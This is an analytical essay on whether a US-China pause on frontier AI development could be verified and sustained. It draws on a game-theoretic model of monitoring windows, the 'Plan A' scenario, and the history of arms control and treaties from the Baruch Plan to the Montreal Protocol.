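In the main example, installed compute doubles every six months whether or not anyone is using it to improve AI. Research has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed of research. After 24 months of full compliance, the gap between the two countries is unchanged, but the follower has 16 times as much compute and could do research four times as fast. A breach that begins at that point therefore takes much less time to succeed than one that begins at the start of the agreement.

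| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Most each side would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

Catch-up time falls to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the countries can no longer support the agreement. Negotiators who looked only at the capability gap would see no change. A fixed standard that gives inspectors ten months to find a breach is adequate on the first day of the pause, but it is too slow a year later, when the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up.

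Several changes to the example move the date a long way:

| Change to the main example | Last month at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
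| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

The result for half-price monitoring is better than it looks, because the proposed pause lasts 36 months and by month 31.8 a breach could no longer succeed before the scheduled restart.

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation more valuable without making a breach more attractive. In Gan's simulation, it lowers the risk of catastrophe over a complete 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%. Cutting the game's 10% risk by the same proportion raises the payoff from mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Each side then gains less by cheating and can bear more monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

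Equal compute has the opposite effect. A follower that is six months behind but has the leader's compute, and relies entirely on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either side would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough and the agreement could start. If the two countries are also equal in capability, any breach puts the cheater ahead at once, so the outcome depends on how long a lead it needs. No agreement can start if a six-month lead is decisive, but one can hold until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months.

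These results give a strong reason to prepare the response in advance, since every month spent restarting uses up part of the window. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that an agreement is likely to be more stable if chips only report how their owners use them than if chips enforce the rules themselves, provided the agreement would address the risks while verification works. If chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly learned to bypass this enforcement may build up a lead while its rival works out how to unlock its own chips. If chips only report use, a state can cheat suddenly, but its rival can respond just as suddenly.

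### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and the results are sensitive to them. The game's risks (10%, 20% and 40%) are also lower than those in the AI development simulation it is based on, where full-speed development by one country carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. When Gan uses the simulation's risks in the game, a race becomes so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breach. The threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. In a milder version, with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, cooperation adds so little value that the agreement lasts only until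 month 0.1.

So greater danger has mixed effects here, whereas it favours restraint in most models of the race itself. It gives both countries more reason to agree, but it can also remove the punishment that deters them from cheating, at least where the only punishment is to resume the race. A treaty with another penalty might avoid this problem, but Gan does not model one.

Deterrence in this model also offers little protection against a country that cheats anyway, which would succeed 68% of the time at the minimum level of monitoring. That does not matter if governments calculate as the model assumes. To hold the chance of success to 10% for a government that calculates differently, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, more than three times what they would pay for.

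The model also assumes that the leader has lost its position once the follower passes the leader's frozen level. Yet in the simulation, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. The window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack or coerce its rival.

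Gan's model leaves out false alarms, which could restart a race between two countries that were both complying. It also doesn't let the countries renegotiate, though repeated renewals might make cooperation easier by giving each side future benefits to protect. It counts the resources spent on monitoring, but not the security a state may lose by letting inspectors in. These gaps make the 18.9-month figure useless as a forecast. The shrinking window is a more robust result, because it appears in every version Gan tests where the window starts above zero.

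### Plan A

Gan presents the model as a test for Plan A, a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which describes itself as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, and governments deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction".

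Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the deal is meant to survive without trust. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them all to data centres that the other side can audit. The planners think they could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans. The pause lasts five years in Gan's account of the plan, compared with less than three in the most favourable case in the table above.

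That comparison is too harsh on Plan A, because the cheat in Gan's model secretly resumes its whole national programme, while a cheat under Plan A would have only its hidden chips. By Gan's formula, a project with 1% of the compute does its own research at a tenth of the speed. The planners calculate that a programme using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Publishing all research would help secret projects, though. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the planners, estimates that 38% of total progress would leak in a form they could use, and puts the risk of such a project overtaking the deal at around 20%.

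The planners also call growing compute "dry tinder" because it would speed up a race if the deal collapsed. In Gan's model, a pause that froze compute as well would stop the window from shrinking. Plan A lets compute grow anyway, partly so that developers can afford safer but less efficient methods. To reduce the danger, it would put America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where neither owner could defend them. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own machines as it left, and both would rely on agreed reserves of chips. This might limit the damage from an open collapse, but only if both governments carried out the demolition during a crisis. *Five counterintuitive insights* reports a colleague's estimate that the deal has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years.

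Gan's model and Plan A both leave out how the two countries would come to agree. Enough monitoring turns Gan's prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, where both countries racing is still a stable outcome even when inspections are good and cheap. Friedman makes a similar complaint about Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy needs. According to Friedman, the planners give Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening.

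They do give China a reason to sign, because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Gan's pause doesn't offer that gain, because it preserves each country's share of control. If the leader would take 60% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from pausing and the agreement holds only until month 2.9. A deal that let the weaker country catch up would give it more reason to comply, but the stronger one would have to give up its lead.

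## What the statistics of past arms control and treaties show

In Gan's model, two rivals sign an agreement whenever sufficient monitoring would cost them less than racing. Real governments seldom sign arms control agreements. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) counts about 225 since 1713, or roughly seven a decade, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

### When rivals have signed

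The count uses Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's broad 1961 definition of arms control, which includes any military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. A written text with explicit rules qualifies even if it is not a treaty, and so does one that victors impose. The dataset therefore includes the Treaty of Versailles, although that treaty provides little evidence about restraint between equals such as the United States and China.

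Vaynman also codes how much information each agreement requires the parties to share, from self-reports and notice of military exercises at the low end to observation or inspection by others at the high end. The statistical tests compare pairs of states, including pairs that signed no agreement, because looking only at agreements could not show what makes an agreement more likely.

The main finding is that domestic political volatility, meaning events that might alter a country's foreign policy, makes an agreement more likely. Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, which used data for 1816 to 2007, found this effect for both leadership change and public unrest, such as a wave of riots, after controlling for other causes. The explanation is that upheaval in one country makes its rival less sure of what it previously believed.

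Uncertainty about a rival can make a monitored agreement possible, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a closely monitored agreement is worth 5 to a state if its rival complies and −3 if its rival cheats, because inspectors limit the damage. Without monitoring, the figures are 6 and −10. A state that is 90% sure its rival would cheat expects −2.2 from the monitored agreement and −8.4 from the unmonitored one, so it signs neither. If a new government in the rival country leads the state to lower its estimate of the chance of cheating to 50%, the monitored agreement is worth 1 and the unmonitored one −2, so it signs only the monitored one. Vaynman calls this path "risking". In the other path, "hedging", states that used to rely on an informal understanding become less sure of each other and write it down, with light reporting duties.

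Vaynman's main example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of that range. Three months before the signing, President Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Vaynman thinks doubts like these probably made the treaty possible. But leaders change far more often than rivals sign agreements, so most changes of leadership must not lead to an agreement. The finding is a reason to have a draft AI agreement ready when a government changes, but not a way to predict whether rivals will sign it.

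The record of past arms control also counts against the common view that arms control has to wait for good relations. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty in a tense period, while the Soviet Union was violating two earlier agreements. The two sides dealt with those violations only in 1989. How tense the period was is partly a matter of judgement, though, because talks on the same missiles failed between 1980 and 1983 and succeeded after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to change Soviet policy. SALT I, the 1972 agreement that limited the superpowers' long-range missiles, came during a thaw.

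*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) looks at whether governments want an agreement in the first place, which comes before the details of checking it. In Weisiger's view, great-power leaders have not seen the lack of an agreement as harmful enough to seek one. Each side also worries that if it seems eager, the other will demand political concessions in return. Both obstacles could affect AI talks even if inspectors had perfect instruments.

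### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse to let inspectors go wherever they like because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see things that would help their own government in a war. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why agreements are rare, because a state could prove its compliance by allowing that access.

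In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. The chance of detection has to be high enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but inspections must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement (the security requirement). If the watching state's own spies and satellites are good enough, the two can make a "closed deal" without inspectors. Otherwise they need an "open deal", which is possible only if the monitoring that deters cheating is also safe to allow.

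The transparency requirement has a formula. If payoffs in the next period count as much as those today, an agreement can deter cheating when (λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S is at least λG − k:

- λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within one period, and k is its cost.
- G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than under punishment.
- S is the total value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war.
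- τ is the chance of detecting a programme that has not yet succeeded.

With the illustrative values λ = 0.1, k = 0.5, G = 20 and S = 5, τ must be at least 22%. If λ doubles to 0.2 and nothing else changes, τ must be at least 62.5%. If any inspections with more than a 50% chance of detection would reveal too much, the states could agree to limit the slower weapon (λ = 0.1) but not the faster one (λ = 0.2).

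Without the trade-off, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could keep adding monitoring until they had enough. The proofs in Coe and Vaynman's appendix also show that when there is no agreement in the model, a state refuses inspectors even though its rival already knows that it will arm. It does this to protect its prospects in a conflict, so a refusal is not in itself evidence of hidden weapons.

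Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States made this mistake with Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not on its own confirm the suspension, because Iraq had hidden its nuclear progress before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Inspectors therefore needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to conceal weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which hid the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the office guarded him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

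Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because conscription could rapidly enlarge an army and civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to bombers. Inspections had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept them at home because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Inspections can therefore endanger a state by revealing its weakness, even to a friendly country.

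The trade-off eased in at least one Cold War case, the negotiations that led to the INF Treaty. American negotiators first proposed letting inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time, then realised they could not accept such access to their own factories. From 1986 they proposed inspecting only one production plant, and devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals' secrecy had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting military power.

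The arms races in these three cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't show that the trade-off caused 40% of all failures to control arms. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for their variety rather than at random. A government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons may also use inspections as an excuse to reject it. A fuller test would have to include agreements that states considered and rejected. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, signed or not, but it leaves out agreements that nobody thought worth proposing.

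### Which technologies states have managed to limit

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, avoid choosing cases by examining every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They count 24, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Some changed character over time, which gives 29 episodes. Vaynman and Volpe rate each as high or low on two scales:

- Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It is high when the military version looks different, when states develop and deploy it differently, and when converting the civilian version takes a long time. If it is low, states need more monitoring to catch cheats.
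- Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and how cheaply others can adopt it. If it is high, inspections are riskier, because inspectors who come to check one thing may learn about many others.

Counting their results by group gives the following:

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
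| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology (agreement), hypersonic vehicles (none) |
| Hard to tell apart | High (the "dead zone") | 5 | 1 | Biological technology after 1953 (agreement), cyber weapons (none) |

States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where the uses were easy to tell apart, though victors imposed three of those agreements on defeated countries. States reached some agreement in only 4 of the other 11 episodes. If the episodes were independent, a split this one-sided would occur by chance less than once in 4,000 tries. The episodes are not fully independent, since one treaty may cover several weapons, but the pattern is still strong.

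The evidence that integration blocks agreements is much weaker. Among the 11 harder episodes, states reached an agreement in 1 of 5 with high integration and 3 of 6 with low integration. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 35% of the time. The grouping also depends on judgement. Chemical technology and modern biological technology have identical ratings (hard to distinguish, little used by armies, widely used by industry), yet Vaynman and Volpe put chemical technology in the third row and biological technology in the dead zone. Moving chemical technology to the dead zone would almost eliminate the difference, changing the figures to 2 of 6 and 2 of 5. Integration seems to affect the kind of agreement states make more than whether they make one. For widely used weapons such as warships, states mostly relied on their own intelligence or strictly limited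 where and when inspectors could go.

Satellites are better evidence for the dead zone, because the same rivals negotiated before and after the technology changed. In the 1960s, American analysts were confident that they could spot a weapon in orbit, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty has no verification provisions. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that disclosing information to prove compliance could create "an unacceptable risk". Poor relations cannot fully explain the failures, because the same governments signed missile agreements in 1979 and 1987.

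The two studies disagree about one important success. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but reached SALT I eight years later. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, but by the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger. American intelligence had already located the main Soviet launch facilities by 1962, so the problem was telling what they were for.

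Both changes may have helped, but they suggest different remedies for AI. If surveillance was decisive, better monitoring instruments might make an agreement possible. If the change in rockets was decisive, states would have to keep military AI visibly separate from civilian AI. Vaynman is an author of both studies and of *Enemies in Agreement*, so where the three agree, they do not independently confirm each other.

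### Where AI falls on the two scales

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to stay in the dead zone. The signs of a system's military purpose would probably be hidden in its code, and AI will be in so many weapons and products that states will be afraid to let rivals examine it. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit what states do with AI instead of what systems they possess. They acknowledge that others could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done, so this approach would in effect be reactive governance.

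However, AI may not belong in any of Vaynman and Volpe's groups. They excluded technologies that only enable or support weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and general-purpose AI is arguably more like these than like a warship. Most of the excluded technologies would have fallen in the dead zone, and states have never agreed to limit them. Vaynman and Volpe don't count this as evidence for their theory, because states have little to gain from mutual restraint in such technologies. States could gain much more from mutual restraint in frontier AI if the fears of catastrophe are justified, and the past record has no close parallel.

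AI's placement on Vaynman and Volpe's scales also depends on what an agreement would forbid. The scales assume that states want to limit military uses and leave civilian ones alone. A ceiling on the largest training runs would apply to companies and armies alike, so inspectors would not need to know a model's purpose. They would need to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work, such as running a finished model for its users.

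Coe and Vaynman make a useful comparison between two possible nuclear agreements. A ban on producing the material for bombs is easier to check than a ban on turning that material into weapons. The production plants are few, large and slow, whereas weapons work is small, quick and easy to pass off as testing of conventional explosives. Data centres are more like the production plants, and trained models are more like the weapons work. On this reasoning, different parts of AI belong in different places:

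| What an agreement would limit | Telling permitted from forbidden | What inspectors might learn | Closest past group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number and size of large data centres | Fairly easy, because they are big, slow to build and use a lot of power | Little, if they can count from outside | Warships |
| What the chips compute | Hard without access to the machines | Algorithms, customers' data and perhaps military work | Dead zone |
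| Trained models | Very hard, because people can copy, hide and adapt them | Possibly the model itself | Dead zone |

The record is therefore more encouraging for a limit on building data centres than for a limit on models or military uses. But the battleship treaties worked without inspectors partly because outsiders could roughly estimate a battleship's power from features such as its size and guns. A data centre's size is a poorer guide to what it can produce, especially as algorithms improve.

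The trade-off would also differ between countries. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a state that has a free press and where civilian firms own the sites. By this standard, the same inspections would be less risky for the United States than for China, although some American cloud companies also work for the armed forces. One possible solution is a neutral inspector that sees everything but reports only whether each state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep their secrets.

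### Whether treaties achieve their aims

In 2022, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the broadest test of whether treaties work, by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. Their review of 224 studies, which included a meta-analysis pooling earlier results, found that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. According to the summary in *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, the treaties that did work succeeded through socialisation and changing norms rather than through long-term legal mechanisms alone. Enforcement was the only feature negotiators could add to make other treaties more effective.

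This is some evidence for putting penalties in an AI treaty, but "enforcement" can mean several things. Hoffman and colleagues' earlier plan from the same research project, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (2016), counts legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming" as enforcement. The success of trade treaties may also be hard to copy. A country that breaks a trade rule can lose access to its partners' markets, but the parties to an AI agreement might have no comparable benefit to withdraw unless they also shared something valuable, such as chips.

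States also choose which treaties to join, which makes a treaty's effect hard to measure. Suppose 60 out of 100 states would follow a rule anyway, and only those 60 accept a treaty with penalties. Compliance is then 100% among members and zero among non-members, although the treaty has changed no state's behaviour. Conversely, if states write treaties mainly for problems that are getting worse, a treaty that slowed the decline could look like a failure. Both biases could distort estimates of a frontier AI treaty's effect, and with only two or three leading countries, researchers would have almost nothing to compare the treaty with.

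### How agreements end

States left international organisations 188 times between 1945 and 2014, apparently more for geopolitical reasons than because of nationalism at home. *Exit from intergovernmental organizations* (Weyrauch 2021) reports that large statistical studies link withdrawal to a growing gap between a state's preferences and those of the other members.

An international organisation can survive a member's exit. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, are sceptical of any general link between withdrawals and an organisation's death. The conference paper *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* argues that reform is often more likely, and that an exit can even strengthen the organisation. The risk of death grows if a large share of the members leave at about the same time,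 and perhaps if a dominant power leaves.

*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) describes leaving as a way for states to negotiate for change, though one that hurts the states that leave. On this view, the American withdrawal from 66 organisations in January 2026 might be temporary, and most of those organisations might survive it. A frontier AI agreement would be more fragile, because one between the United States and China would end if either left, whereas a body with 150 members can lose one and carry on.

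New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended without either side withdrawing. It entered into force in 2011, allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year and required each country to have no more than 1,550 deployed warheads by February 2018. When the two governments extended it in 2021, Egel and Vaynman noted a "collective sigh of relief". But inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. In 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the numerical limits. The treaty remained binding for its last three years, but each country had to rely on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance. It allowed only one extension, and it expired in February 2026.

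New START mainly covered long-range missiles, which Vaynman and Volpe place in their most favourable group for arms control, and the United States and Russia had decades of experience in inspecting them. These advantages did not preserve the treaty once relations had collapsed. Studies that count only withdrawals would omit its end, because it expired. An AI agreement would probably need renewing more often than a missile treaty because the technology changes faster, and either side could end it at each renewal by doing nothing.

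## How earlier dangerous technologies came under treaty

Counts of past agreements show which technologies states have tended to limit, but not what changed to make an agreement possible, so it helps to follow a few cases in order. Treaties now cover nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and governments reached each by a different route.

### The Baruch Plan

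In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. As Zaidi and Dafoe explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the offer grew out of a State Department report based on the assumption that inspections alone would not be enough. Under the report's plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would also spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

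The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to a United Nations commission on June 14, 1946. In the speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once an adequate system of control was working. Under his plan, no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. He thought that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. He was trying to make punishment fast enough to fall within the response window from the inspection models.

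Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, each country's own laws would punish violators, and the veto would stay.

The order of the steps in Baruch's plan mattered because it began with a survey of Soviet uranium and dealt with the American bombs only late in the process. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. The plan required it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. A survey could also have revealed targets for American bombers.

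Neither government seems to have wanted a deal. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, and his foreign minister condemned the American proposal as a way to keep a monopoly. In the autumn of 1946 a scientific adviser warned that Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether. Stalin then approved a call for permanent international control, while work on the bomb continued. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe and would have it to themselves for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

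The commission approved Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. They suggest that very different circumstances might have, such as rough military parity between the United States and the Soviet Union, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.

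### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the mid-1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both worried that more countries would get nuclear weapons. China tested a bomb in October 1964. American intelligence thought as many as 15 countries had reasons to build their own, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008).

Soviet leaders' greatest fear was that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. The United States had been planning a nuclear-armed NATO fleet, partly to give West Germany a role in nuclear decisions, and CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes the idea as anathema to the Soviet Union. After the United States dropped the plan in 1965, the two governments could start exchanging drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Alberque (2017) argues that they wrote its central articles together so that NATO's existing arrangements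 for sharing American weapons would remain lawful. The two powers first agreed on terms they could both accept, then asked other countries to make most of the sacrifices.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The nuclear powers keep their weapons but promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, a promise worded so loosely that it has had little force. Italian officials complained of "second-class status". India refused to sign because it had rivals in China and Pakistan, and Pakistan refused because India had not signed. Inspections were among the hardest points to settle. Western European governments preferred their own inspectors, whom Moscow did not trust, and the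 joint US-Soviet draft of August 1967 still had no inspection clause. The treaty opened for signature on July 1, 1968, and entered into force in March 1970. France and China joined only in the 1990s.

Five more countries have since built nuclear weapons (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea), though South Africa later gave them up. That is far fewer than American intelligence feared, but it is hard to say how much the treaty contributed. The political scientist Etel Solingen, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, thinks leaders' concern for their own political survival may have mattered more than international constraints. The treaty also lets a country lawfully come close to building a bomb, withdraw and then finish it, a loophole that a State Department analyst spotted before anyone had signed. North Korea left the treaty several years before it acquired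 nuclear weapons.

### Inspections before and after Iraq

Under the original inspection system, each country declared its nuclear material and inspectors checked the accounts. This worked well where it applied. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no attempt to divert a significant quantity of material from an inspected site. But the inspectors had little power to look for undeclared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had built secret sites and come close to a bomb. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that the IAEA failed to notice.

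The shock of Iraq led governments to strengthen the system, a reactive change within a treaty that was already binding. Countries that accept the 1997 Additional Protocol must also report on mines, centrifuge factories and some research. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some exceptions, take environmental samples anywhere in the country. This lets them follow up tips from national intelligence agencies, which they previously had little authority to do.

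Baker reports no known major failure of the stronger system. But it has hardly been tested, because Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapon while applying it, and an undiscovered programme would not appear in the record. Inspectors are also slow to reach firm conclusions. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries under the stronger system had undeclared nuclear activities. When the IAEA finds a violation, it can only report it to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies.

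### Two bans on poisons, one with inspectors

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states keep making them. Around 1970 governments began to deal with the two kinds of weapons separately because a biological ban looked easier to agree on. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, after advisers judged them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union opposed inspections, and Western governments saw little reason to insist on them. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975.

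The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed tainted meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only when scientists defected, the first of them in 1989. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) take the episode as evidence that an AI agreement would need verification. The episode also suggests that a power that sees little use for a weapon cannot assume its rival agrees.

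Chemical weapons had also lost much of their value to the great powers, whose troops had masks and protective suits. They remained deadly against people without such equipment, as Iraq showed in the 1980s by using them against Iran and its own Kurdish population. The great powers therefore had little to lose from a ban and some reason to want other countries bound by one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997.

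Support from the chemical industry helps explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. American chemical companies wanted to distance themselves from the weapons. They advised the negotiators and hosted trial inspections, which helped produce procedures that protected trade secrets. The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, and the American industry association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. By contrast, American drug companies resisted intrusive inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected a proposed inspection system for that treaty in 2001, partly because it might expose commercial secrets.

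The chemical treaty's inspectors routinely visit declared factories, and by 2023 they had overseen the destruction of all the stocks that members declared. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another, but none ever has. Despite inspections, Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and the other members suspended some of its rights in 2021.

### The Montreal Protocol

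In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Thirteen years later, in Montreal, governments agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century.

A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. American firms already faced limits at home that their foreign competitors did not, so an international rule would make competition fairer for them. DuPont also expected regulation to create a market for substitutes it could sell. It could afford the change because CFCs were a small part of its business.

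The Montreal Protocol required its members to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting to them. Each new member therefore made staying out more costly for the rest. The treaty could enter into force only when its members accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for it. China and India joined after the fund was agreed.

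Members of the Montreal Protocol can also tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, without a new round of ratification. In 1990, three years after the protocol was signed, they replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out.

The Montreal Protocol has no international inspectors. Governments report their own production, and scientists measure the gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. A secret AI training run would release nothing comparable that distant monitoring stations could measure.

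### The four compared

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why the great powers agreed | They kept their own arsenals and feared newcomers | The United States saw little military use; the Soviet Union cheated | Limited military use and fear of spread | Substitutes were in prospect |
| Verification | Inspections, much stronger after Iraq | None | Inspections of factories and stocks | Self-reports and air measurements |
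| Side benefits for members | Civilian nuclear technology | Few | Continued trade in chemicals | Continued trade, and aid for poorer members |
| Time taken | 23 years from first use to signature (1945–1968) | 47 years from the ban on use (1925–1972) | 68 years from the ban on use (1925–1993) | 13 years from the warning (1974–1987) |

The starting dates are not equivalent, so the last row shows the pace only roughly. The first row matters more for AI. When the great powers signed, they either kept the weapon, already saw little value in it, or had found a replacement. The Baruch Plan was the only proposal here that would have made a leading power give up a technology it considered decisive, and it failed.

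### How well the comparison with AI holds

Writers on AI treaties turn to nuclear history more than any other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Many of them stress the same differences between AI and nuclear weapons: companies lead AI development, software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI changes faster, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides examples of failed approaches to avoid, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not make an AI treaty more likely, since governments also discussed the Baruch Plan seriously and did not adopt it.

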